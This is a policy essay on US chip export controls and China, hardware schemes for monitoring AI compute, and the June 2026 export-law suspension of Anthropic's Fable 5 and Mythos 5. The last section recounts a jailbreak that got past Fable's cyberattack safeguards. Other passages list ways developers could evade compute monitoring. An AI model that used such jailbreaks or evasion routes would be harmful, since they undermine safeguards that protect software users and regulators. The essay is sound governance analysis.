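The meeting also did little to support the leverage argument. Dan Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group concluded that China had gained an easing of the technology embargo and that "strategically, the US has indeed gained nothing". She was speaking of relations in general, but her judgement also applies to AI. Neither American concessions on chips nor American restrictions have brought any visible Chinese limit on AI development.

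### What Chinese officials and academics say

Chinese officials object strongly to the controls, but mostly in trade terms. On 17 November the commerce ministry accused the United States of stretching the concept of national security, abusing export controls and departing from the consensus between the two leaders. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* reports that the ministry threatened countermeasures but also asked for consultation. Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* reports that the foreign ministry called the new US rule economic coercion and an unreasonable attempt to hold back Chinese technology.

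In these statements, Beijing accuses Washington of using national security as an excuse. China's commerce ministry used almost the same words in June, when the United States was closing other gaps in the chip rules (Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices*, 2026). None of the three statements mentions AI safety, possibly because BIS has rarely used it to justify the rules.

The ministry's complaint of "technological hegemony" comes closest in the official record to what the mistrust argument predicts. It followed Amodei's September essay, which did combine safety with chip controls. Beijing otherwise presents safety and the controls separately. Two days after the ministries' protests, Xi asked for more cooperation on AI risks. Mao Ning has called AI a common asset of humanity and warned against closed blocs and ideological barriers, according to UA.News' *China urges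 against blocs in AI development*. Her remark could be a criticism of the controls as well as an appeal for common rules.

An agreement with the Netherlands shows that China can cooperate with a country that restricts its chip industry. The Dutch government limits exports of ASML's chipmaking machines, but in November 2026 the two countries' foreign ministers issued a joint statement that supported international rules on military AI and promised further talks on export controls. El-Balad, an Egyptian news site, reports this, citing the South China Morning Post. Beijing had a reason to be friendly, however, because the Dutch minister opposes an American bill that would tighten the limits on chipmaking equipment.

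The Chinese academics who comment in these reports are mostly scholars of international relations. Chen Hong of East China Normal University told Global Times that the Remote Access Rule reflected domestic pressure and struggles between American departments. Experts who share his view would attribute the rule to Washington politics rather than to a hidden safety aim. But a state newspaper's choice of experts is weak evidence of what technical safety researchers think in private.

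### What rivals can share

In the early 1960s, the United States helped its main enemy, the Soviet Union, make its nuclear weapons safer by sharing the basic design of permissive action links. These locks prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

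RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws two lessons from this case. The first is that experts need to know each other beforehand. American and Soviet specialists did, but a lack of earlier contact made similar cooperation with China and Pakistan harder. The second is that a safety device can encourage people to take more risks. American officials feared that Pakistan would keep its nuclear weapons at higher readiness if they had better locks. Similarly, an army might give AI more dangerous tasks once the AI seemed reliable.

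AI safety methods are often harder to separate from the technology than a lock is. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. It can make a model refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes the model more useful, and a government can use it to enforce political orthodoxy. Developers can use a test of hacking ability to train a model to hack. Research into how models work internally has sometimes led to more efficient designs, which would particularly help developers who are short of chips. RAND accepts that Chinese researchers would probably discover most of these methods themselves, but thinks a delay of even a few months could matter.

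Bucknall and colleagues turn these worries into four questions. Would joint work make AI everywhere more capable? Would it help the rival more than oneself? Would it reveal other secrets? Would it give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software? They apply the questions to four areas of research.

| Area | Example | Main danger | Suitability |
|---|---|---|---|
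| Verification | Confirming how much compute a training run used | Inspectors learn about hardware and security | Better |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | States push standards that favour their own companies | Better |
| Infrastructure | Shared computers or software for safety research | The partner uses them to build stronger AI | Harder |
| Evaluations | Tests for help with biological weapons | The tests reveal knowledge about weapons | Harder |

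Verification suits cooperation between rivals because it usually confirms a claim that a country has already made. If China declares that a model took a certain amount of compute to train, the United States can check whether that is true without learning how to train a better one. Under the Open Skies Treaty, states let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. An AI treaty could limit inspections similarly. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the checking tools in public and paying people who find weaknesses, to guard against hidden flaws.

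Brundage and Werner also expect a treaty to rely on tracking compute. The chip controls make this tracking harder. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's compute, so an honest Chinese declaration would include hundreds of thousands of chips that American law forbade China to have. Beijing is unlikely to list them unless Washington first promises not to use the list for prosecutions or new restrictions. Beijing also suspects that American chips may contain tracking devices.

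Protocols are an easier place to start. RAND recommends topics such as risk management, the levels of danger at which a developer should act, and incident reporting. When RAND published its advice in January 2025, all three of China's AI regulations already required some form of incident reporting, so the United States could learn from China's experience.

Bessent's agenda for the dialogue mostly stays within these limits. The two governments could agree to make developers test a model's hacking ability before release, and even agree on what a test report should contain, without exchanging the test itself. The incident channel needs more precise rules than the governments have published. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that nobody has said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The governments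 would also have to define an incident, because otherwise each could decide after the event whether it has anything to report. If an American company's agents break into a Chinese server during a test, Washington may regard it as a company's mistake and Beijing as an attack.

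## Can the machinery of chip controls be used to enforce safety rules?

Some of the machinery of chip controls can be used to enforce safety rules, but not the parts a safety treaty would need most. The controls give the US government a fair idea of who buys AI chips but almost no idea of what anyone trains on them. If Congress passed a domestic safety rule, the government could use the same customer checks to enforce it right away. Devices that could confirm the size of a training run or the result of a safety test are still years away, and China has reason to distrust them if the United States alone builds and operates them.

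### What a safety regulator needs to know

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) groups the duties of AI developers under four headings: notifying the government before a very large training run, describing how they protect the model from theft, reporting large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, and sharing safety test results. The chip controls overlap mainly with the reporting of data centres and cloud jobs.

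| What a safety rule needs to know | What the chip controls reveal | What could supply the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Who is developing the model | The customers of some foreign data centres, and their owners | The same checks inside the United States |
| Where the chips are | Their approved destination at the time of export | Location verification, inspections |
| How large the training run is | How much compute a data centre's Chinese customers can use in total | Cloud billing records, counters on the chips |
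| What the developer is training | Almost nothing, unless the exporter claims the exemption for recommender systems | Reports from the developer, records of the run |
| Whether the model passed its tests | Nothing | Independent evaluators |
| Whether the weights are secure | For H200 sales to China, the site's physical security and a promise about transfers | Security audits |

Cloud companies already hold much of the missing information. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware and rates how ready each one is. Billing records, which show how many chips a customer used and for how long, are ready now. Software can also distinguish AI training from other work by its power use and network traffic. It was 95 percent accurate across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who try to disguise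 their work. Customer checks need a little more work, because a customer can split a job among several providers that don't share information with each other.

These measures would require new law, though not new chips, because export rules don't apply to chips installed in the United States, where most of the largest training runs take place. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required American developers and data centres to report large training runs and computing clusters, until Trump revoked it. Ansari takes the order as evidence that such reporting is administratively possible, but nobody found out how accurate the reports would be if companies had a reason to lie.

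BIS could also attach safety conditions to export licences. It already makes H200 licences depend on physical security and on keeping out unauthorised remote users. It could also ask for a safety plan or test results, which would give foreign developers a reason to test their models, but the condition would not apply to American developers.

### What the 12,000,000 threshold measures

The Remote Access Rule's threshold of 12,000,000 TPP looks like the compute thresholds in safety rules, but a cluster of that size is far too small to train a leading model. At 16-bit precision it performs at most 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second, which falls to 3 × 10^17 at 40 percent utilisation. Belfield describes 10^26 operations as the level that had emerged by 2024 as a standard for extra scrutiny. A run of that size would take

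10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^17) ≈ 3.3 × 10^8 seconds

or about ten and a half years. Training with eight-bit numbers could halve the time, which would still be useless to a developer trying to keep up with competitors.

Earlier American rules aimed at the most advanced models set much higher thresholds. Biden's order applied to clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second. A leaked draft of the AI Diffusion Rule, described in Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked. Here’s what you need to know*, cited the dangers of models trained with 10^26 operations and set its limits accordingly.

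| Threshold | TPP | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Access Rule | 12 million | 10.6 years |
| Draft AI Diffusion Rule, limit for most countries in 2025 | 507 million | 91 days |
| Draft AI Diffusion Rule, largest approved cluster in early 2025 | 633 million | 73 days |
| Biden's 2023 order, cluster reporting | 1.6 billion | 29 days |

The training times all assume 16-bit training at 40 percent utilisation. On that basis, a cluster at the draft limits could train a model using 10^26 operations in two or three months. Someone worried about such models would choose a limit in roughly this way.

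The Remote Access Rule also adds up the compute used by all of a data centre's Chinese customers. A hundred small firms renting eight H100s each would put the data centre over the threshold, although none of them could train a significant model. Jones Day describes the threshold as marking a "significant volume of computing power", and that seems to be what BIS wanted to limit. The threshold makes much more sense as a way to reduce China's total supply of compute than as a test for dangerous training runs.

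A safety regulator might still want a low threshold for two reasons. With a higher threshold, a developer could rent many clusters that each stayed just below it. Adapting a finished model also usually takes less than one percent of the compute used to train it. A cluster at the low threshold could perform 10^24 operations, one percent of 10^26, in about 39 days, which is enough to remove an open-weight model's safeguards or train it further for hacking. To detect such adaptation, a regulator would have to ask what customers were doing with the chips, but BIS mostly asks about customers' identities.

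### Location verification and the Chip Security Act

Officials could use location verification to check whether a chip had left the country it was sold to. In the design that Ansari considers closest to being ready for use, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets an upper limit on the distance. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres away and cannot be in mainland China. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer.

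This should be cheap. Ansari cites an estimate that it would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years, and rates the software version as near-term. A version with strong protection against tampering still needs research. Google's parent company, Alphabet, already uses something similar to guard the AI chips in its data centres, according to unnamed sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

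A thief could defeat the location check by copying the chip's secret key into another device, and an owner could defeat it by never connecting the chip to the internet. In the second case, officials would at least know that the chip wasn't responding, though it might be broken. The bigger limitation is that a chip can pass every check in Malaysia while training a model for a company in Beijing.

The Chip Security Act would require safeguards against the diversion of advanced AI chips sent abroad. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). On 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott became the last of the congressional leaders involved to agree to attach it to the annual defence bill, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher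 curbs on Nvidia*. The Act was not yet law then, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

The bill is less strict than its supporters suggest. The committee's text gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism", which can be location software or a programme of on-site audits. ZDNet Korea notes that the text does not force anyone to adopt tracking or remote shut-off, and that Commerce can waive parts of it to protect American competitiveness. Eastland's sources said the bill had changed little since. Senator Elizabeth Warren, however, said that any chip leaving the country "should be tagged", and a Reuters report in The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, says the bill requires chipmakers to track their processors.

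Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the Act calls for "periodic" rather than random audits. Someone who knows when the auditors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand. The point applies to any inspection, including one under a safety treaty.

Industry's main objection was that the technology might not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chipmakers, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who cosponsors the bill, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had reacted in private with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry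 Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's request to confirm this.

Nvidia's own actions have since made the objection hard to maintain. On 30 November it announced that specialist AI chip rental companies outside the United States must adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report processors' locations for government audits. This shows that tracking works with customers who cooperate, but smugglers are harder to track.

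Trade groups also say that tracking would put off foreign buyers and help Chinese competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. This objection is more serious because it would apply even if the technology worked perfectly.

Neither side has argued much about AI safety. In Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, defends the bill as a way to protect American industry and jobs and to keep computing power from adversaries. Knowing where the chips are would still help a safety regulator, who cannot inspect a data centre without knowing it exists.

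### Chips that report or limit their own use

If a chip counted its operations, a regulator could use the count to work out how large a training run was. The cheapest way to build such a chip is to reuse counters that the H100 already has. Nvidia included them for diagnosing faults, though, and Ansari considers them the weakest option because the chip's own control software gives access to them.

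Another design spreads about 10,000 small security blocks across the chip. Each block allows a set amount of computation, then disables part of the chip until it receives a new licence signed with the regulator's key. At 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would take up about half a percent of the 80 billion on an H100, though Ansari suspects they are too small to hold proper defences against tampering.

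A third approach routes all the AI chip's data through a separate processor in a sealed case. If anyone opens the case, the processor erases its secrets. The sealed case is easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, but nobody has worked out how much routing the data this way would slow the chip down.

None of these designs has a purpose-built working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years before enough of the world's chips had the feature. The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and chipmakers or intelligence agencies may be further along in secret.

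Older chips would remain a problem even after that. Today's chips will be a tiny share of the world's AI compute by then, but 30,000 H100s will still be able to perform 10^26 operations in about 100 days. Epoch AI estimates that over 20 times that many chips have been smuggled into China.

Counting operations also doesn't show what they produced. Under one proposal, the developer would save copies of the model during training and give inspectors a digital fingerprint of each. The inspectors would later repeat a few short stretches of the training and check that each leads from one saved copy to the next. These checks could run on computers that both sides trust, to keep the model secret. Researchers have not yet found a version that is both efficient and provably secure.

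Another possibility is the secure mode built into the H100, which runs software in an isolated part of the chip and can produce a signed statement of what ran there. A developer might one day use it to prove that a model got a particular score on a particular safety test, without showing anyone the model. That would come closest to what a safety rule needs. But the mode did not support work spread over many chips, as leading models require, and the proof would not show whether the test was any good.

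Developers might also get around such devices without tampering with them. They could secretly train a large model and distill it into a smaller one that stays below the threshold, or divide a run among several providers. For direct attacks on the chips, Ansari distinguishes attackers by their resources. Ordinary companies would mostly look for software flaws, which chipmakers know how to guard against. Well-funded criminal groups could attack some chips physically. A state could open a chip and alter its circuits, but it could hardly do this to thousands of chips, so the greater danger is that it plants a flaw during manufacture.

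For this reason Ansari thinks the devices only need to make cheating expensive and leave evidence of tampering. That standard is better suited to enforcing a treaty than to stopping smuggling, because a government that has signed a treaty has something to lose if inspectors find a chip that someone has opened, while a smuggler has already broken the law.

### Making access to chips depend on safety

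Belfield proposes an international Secure Chips Agreement that would build on the export controls. It borrows from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and would let a country import advanced chips only if a new international AI agency had certified the country's safety regulation. Unlike the AI Diffusion Rule, the agreement would give China a way to qualify.

The agreement would start by giving every advanced chip a serial number and a registry entry. It would then add records of each change of owner, with random audits, followed by security features on the chips themselves. Finally, the registry would support the agency's checks on training. Ansari rates a registry as near-term and physical inspection as possible now, so the agreement could begin before anyone redesigned a chip.

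The plan depends on a small number of companies making the chips. Belfield notes that many steps in the supply chain have only one to three suppliers, while the goods covered by nuclear export rules have 6 to 59 manufacturers each. A country that can make its own chips has less reason to join and can train models outside the registry. China cannot yet make its own chips on a large scale, but Belfield expects the institutions to take "years or decades" to build.

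It is also unclear whether the agreement would bind the United States. American companies get most of their AI chips from Taiwan, so an import rule could in principle apply to them too, but the US government seems very unlikely to let an international agency cut off that supply. Belfield also proposes a US-led project in which allied countries would train the most advanced models together, leaving agreements with adversaries to the last phase. Chinese officials could easily conclude that the whole scheme was designed to keep China behind.

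More ambitious proposals would put all large-scale training under joint control. Ansari discusses a global "pause button" that would combine a chip registry with limits built into the chips, so that processors stop after a set number of operations. A related idea would require several governments to sign electronically before a large run could start. Nobody has built a prototype of this second system, and Ansari calls the idea speculative. Its designers would have to decide who signs, who holds the keys, and what happens when one government doesn't answer.

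Developers could also escape such a regime by spreading training over many small sites. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, and in one case the sites exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. These models are small by current standards, and it is unclear whether the method can scale to the most advanced ones. If it can, regulators will no longer be able to detect large training runs reliably by looking for large data centres.

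Ansari estimates that the United States and its allies may lose their hold on chip manufacturing between about 2032 and 2036. Even if work began now, devices that take six to eight years to develop and distribute would arrive just as that hold was weakening.

### The dispute over the H20

China has already objected to the idea of tracking devices in American chips. In July 2025, the month Washington allowed H20 sales to resume, China's internet regulator called in Nvidia to explain alleged tracking and remote shut-off functions in the chip. Nvidia denied that the H20 had such functions and publicly rejected building them into its products.

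Chinese officials' accusation remains unproven, but Foster had raised the idea two months earlier, when he said he wanted chips to report their location and eventually to be unable to start without a valid export licence. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that he plans to introduce a bill next year requiring every advanced processor to verify its licence before going online. The Chip Security Act would only help officials find diverted chips and would not let them switch the chips off.

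Beijing later discouraged purchases of the H20, but it also wanted customers for Huawei, so it is unclear how much the suspected tracking mattered. The dispute at least gave Chinese officials a security argument for buying Chinese chips. This is a problem for plans to monitor Chinese training through American hardware, because the more control Washington has over a chip, the more reason Chinese developers have to train on other hardware that American devices can't monitor.

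Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist any system that lets the United States disable their data centres, and considers remote shut-off speculative for political reasons, regardless of its technical prospects. The International Atomic Energy Agency, by comparison, inspects nuclear sites with the consent of their governments and cannot switch off a reactor. Location checks impose much less on the buyer than a shut-off function does, and trying to require both could cause both to fail.

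### Could the same device serve a treaty?

A device that the United States introduced to catch Chinese smugglers could later help verify a treaty with China, but probably not if the United States ran the system. Timing a chip's reply works the same way whoever runs the servers, but China would have good reason to reject the rest of an American system, including its secret keys, list of chip locations, and software updates.

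Software updates may be the hardest of these to solve. An H100 runs control software only if it carries the right digital signature, which the chip checks using keys fixed at manufacture. Even if Chinese engineers inspected the code and found nothing wrong, Washington could later order Nvidia to sign an update that added a shut-off function. One answer is for the chip to accept an update only if both countries have signed it. The security processor's design could also be made public. Ansari mentions open-source designs that outsiders can already examine, though China would still need to confirm that the factory had followed the published design, perhaps by cutting open randomly chosen chips.

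The two governments would also have to limit what the device reveals. A treaty might need it to report only the country where a chip is and the total number of operations the chip has performed. The device would not need a shut-off function, because governments could respond to a violation politically. If the negotiators wanted one, they could require a majority of the member states to approve each use. The United States would then have to accept that other countries could vote to stop its chips.

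The device would have to be in American data centres too. The Chip Security Act covers only chips sent abroad, so as written it would let Washington monitor other countries without being monitored itself. China would be very unlikely to sign a treaty on those terms. The United States would in turn want similar devices in Huawei's chips, and only Beijing can order Huawei to install them.

If Washington gives the first chip location data to prosecutors, Chinese negotiators will expect prosecutors to get treaty data too. A treaty could forbid this, but the ban would be more credible if a separate international body ran its own servers and issued new keys.

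The first checks under a treaty may rely on ordinary inspections rather than special chips. Inspectors can count servers, compare serial numbers with a registry and read the electricity meter. Ansari considers inspections and coarse power monitoring ready now. A meter can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, so inspectors would still have to ask questions and look at records. But both governments would understand how this evidence was obtained, whereas neither can yet say the same of evidence from a sealed processor designed by the other.

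## What happened when export law was used against a model judged dangerous?

In June 2026 the US government used export law to make Anthropic withdraw two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *License to model* (2026), a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer, describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models. The government acted quickly after hearing that people could get past Fable's safeguards, and Fable returned with tighter safeguards. The order had serious flaws as a safety measure, because it had no published criteria and separated users by nationality, which is a poor guide to how dangerous they are.

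### From the first letter to the models' return

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Mythos 5 is exceptionally good at finding flaws in software, so Anthropic gave it only to selected companies and US government agencies. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards meant to stop people using it for cyberattacks. The American and British governments had reviewed Fable before the release, according to the think tank CEPA. A person close to Anthropic told reporters that the US government had also approved it (Miami Herald).

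The reported trigger was a jailbreak. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites press reports that an American company alerted senior officials to the problem. The company told them that researchers had found a way past the model's safeguards, which could let users find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, published in the legal publication Lawfare, that the company was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute.

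The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said it made a "cyber weapon" usable and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence. It described the technique as little more than asking Fable to read some code and fix the faults. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic had a product to defend, but an independent evaluator could check its claim about GPT-5.5.

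The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday, 12 June. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company to apply for a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Export law treats anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident as foreign, so the order also covered some of Anthropic's staff in the United States. Lutnick said he was concerned that military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to a Reuters report cited in Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (2026).

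Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. Companies that used them through other firms' cloud platforms lost access too.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick lifted Mythos 5's licence requirement for a list of organisations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees, while Fable remained unavailable. Anthropic described the organisations as American ones that run and defend critical infrastructure. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote that the company had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for releasing the models, but he did not elaborate.

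Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored both models the next day (Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable returned with extra safeguards that addressed the government's concerns, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's first letter was an "is-informed" letter, which BIS can use to tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement applies at once, without the public comment period that normally precedes a new rule. BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Anthropic announced that it had received one, and Bloomberg published the text four days later.

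Lutnick cited two legal powers. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert quoted by the Miami Herald said the department had never used it. The second allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities provide some factual basis for citing that risk, but finds no precedent for using the second power to restrict every foreign person in the world.

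It is also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. When someone in London sends Fable a question, Anthropic's computers run the model and send back an answer. The user never receives the model's weights or source code. Under the regulations, a company exports something by sending it out of the country, and makes a "deemed export" by releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States.

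Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that ordinary use of Fable probably fits neither definition. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. BIS had also said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Companies have relied on those opinions for years. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, another sign that existing law did not cover remote use.

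The government could answer that the risk of distillation makes access equivalent to a release. The essay's counterexample is ordinary software. Programmers can, with effort, work out a program's source code from the version a computer runs, but the regulations don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

Another argument is that the models' answers might themselves count as technology, which the regulations define as information needed to develop or use a controlled item. Instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. Rozenshtein considers this arguable, but it would justify banning all foreign use only if Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block such answers, which the two sides dispute. Lutnick's letter also restricted the models themselves and did not identify any controlled items that their answers would help to make.

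A model's weights would have been the easiest part to control, because they are the technology itself. But a rule limited to weights would have affected only Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom may have been needed to fix the jailbreak.

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing partly that it exceeded the department's powers. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so a court may never have to decide whether it did. The Remote Access Rule of November mostly avoids that question by requiring a licence for the chips sent to a data centre, which are clearly exports.

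### Did the order make anyone safer?

The best argument for the order is that it worked fast. CEPA reports that Anthropic disabled Fable within 24 hours of the company's complaint to officials. A normal rulemaking would have taken months, and if Sacks was right about the jailbreak, many people had access to a tool for serious cyberattacks. The export lawyer Loveless adds in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have always covered software and other intangible technology, and that frontier AI is the sort of product with both civilian and military uses that they exist to govern.

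The government also had few other tools. Trump's executive order of 2 June had set up only a voluntary review of new models. *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that without a federal AI law, the government can regulate AI companies only through "ad hoc legal contortions". Officials had reportedly first asked Anthropic to pause the release, so they may have turned to export law because persuasion had failed.

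Unlike the chip rules, the order restricted an American developer's product, and it applied to users in allied countries as well as in China. That made it closer to a safety rule than anything BIS had done with chips. But it affected American users only because Anthropic could not check nationality and had to shut the model down worldwide. The shutdown suited the danger better than Lutnick's order, under which a criminal in Ohio could have kept using the jailbreak while a hospital's security team in Lyon lost access.

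Without published criteria, it is hard to judge whether the order was proportionate. Anthropic warned that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no company could release new ones, since every company's safeguards have such weaknesses. Rozenshtein points out that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. These facts don't prove that officials were punishing the company, but a published standard would have let outsiders check whether they treated it like its competitors.

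Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

Cutting off foreign users also took the models away from people who defend computer systems. The European Union had just negotiated access to Mythos 5 for its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, when the order came (German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*). Security professionals protested in an open letter that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders" (quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*). The exemptions of 26 June covered American organisations but not allied ones.

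Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* that access to the best models is becoming part of national cyber defence, and that allies now know Washington can withdraw it without notice. Attackers can still use open-weight models, or closed ones through ordinary customer accounts. A country can therefore lose its best defensive tools while still facing powerful attacks.

Some of their own evidence weakens this point. In a joint British and American evaluation in July, the best closed models achieved the most severe kind of exploit on about 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3, then the strongest open-weight model, achieved it on none. Restricting a closed model can therefore deny attackers a capability they cannot easily get elsewhere. The same gap means defenders lose more when they have to fall back on an open-weight model.

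The short shutdown probably did limited damage. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* argued at the time that other models were good enough for most purposes and that the government would probably restore access, which it did. Woodward and Rogoyski concede that most successful break-ins still exploit basic security failings.

They worry more about how allies will respond. The United States kept the power to cut off civilian GPS in a crisis, and Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. They draw on a Peterson Institute for International Economics article about how ad hoc controls on American models could help China to argue that unexplained restrictions push users towards rival suppliers. William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, recalls in CSIS's *Anthropic and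 the Export Control Dilemma* that strict American controls on satellites, encryption and night-vision equipment encouraged other countries to develop alternatives. But he also considers uncontrolled access to AI dangerous, and doubts that any technical fix will be permanent.

Copying the most advanced AI would be much harder than copying GPS. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves think almost no country except the United States and China could train such models. Allies who want independence from Washington would therefore mostly have to run open-weight models on their own computers, and the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

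In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis accepts that the order may have been misguided but rejects the idea that the United States deliberately used a "kill switch" against Europe. The order did apply to every foreign country. But the motive made little practical difference to a European company that had built Fable into its products.

### What a safety rule would have done differently

A rule designed for safety could still have let the government stop Fable within a day. It would have differed mainly in how officials checked the danger, whom they cut off, and what Anthropic had to do to get the model back.

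| Stage | What happened in June 2026 | What a safety rule would have done |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Voluntary government review | Mandatory testing against a published standard |
| Report of a jailbreak | A company alerted officials in private | Independent evaluators repeat the attack and compare the results with other models |
| Order to stop | Immediate, without details of the evidence | Immediate but temporary, with reasons and a quick appeal |
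| Who loses access | Foreign persons in law, everyone in practice | Everyone who could misuse the capability, wherever they live |
| Exceptions | American organisations, after two weeks | Vetted defenders in the United States and allied countries from the start |
| Return | The government is satisfied after private talks | The repaired model passes the same tests |

Comparing the results with other models' results matters most because it would have tested Anthropic's main defence. Withdrawing Fable achieved very little if a jailbroken version could do only what GPT-5.5 already did for anyone who asked. If it could do much more, Anthropic should have withdrawn it without waiting for an order.

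In June there was no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak was. After the controls ended, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for jailbreaks, SecurityBrief reports. It would measure how much ability a jailbreak unlocks and how wide a range of tasks it affects. A regulator could use such a scale to decide when to stop a model, but companies that sell AI have an interest in a high threshold, so they should not design the scale alone.

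Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments publish their criteria and that developers keep access open for national cybersecurity agencies and operators of critical infrastructure in allied countries, even when they cut off everyone else. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* suggests reviewing the most advanced models jointly with G7 partners and the international network of AI safety institutes. With joint review, allied governments would have known about the jailbreak before their defenders lost access to the model, but more participants could slow decisions and increase leaks.

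Some improvement is possible within export law. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could place the models in a temporary category of controlled items and publish the technical thresholds that concern it. Every developer would then know the standard in advance, but it would still not cover American users. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) similarly argue that export controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI, but that the United States could regulate it better at home without stifling competition.

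A safety rule would also have to cover models that developers run internally. Restricting customers would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack in July, which began in one of OpenAI's own tests.

### Has the government used the power again?

Is-informed letters are confidential, so outsiders cannot be sure whether other AI developers have received one. The government can also get a similar result without a letter. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes these partners as vetted, and OpenAI had shared their names with the government. OpenAI called the limit a short-term step while it worked with officials on a repeatable process for future releases.

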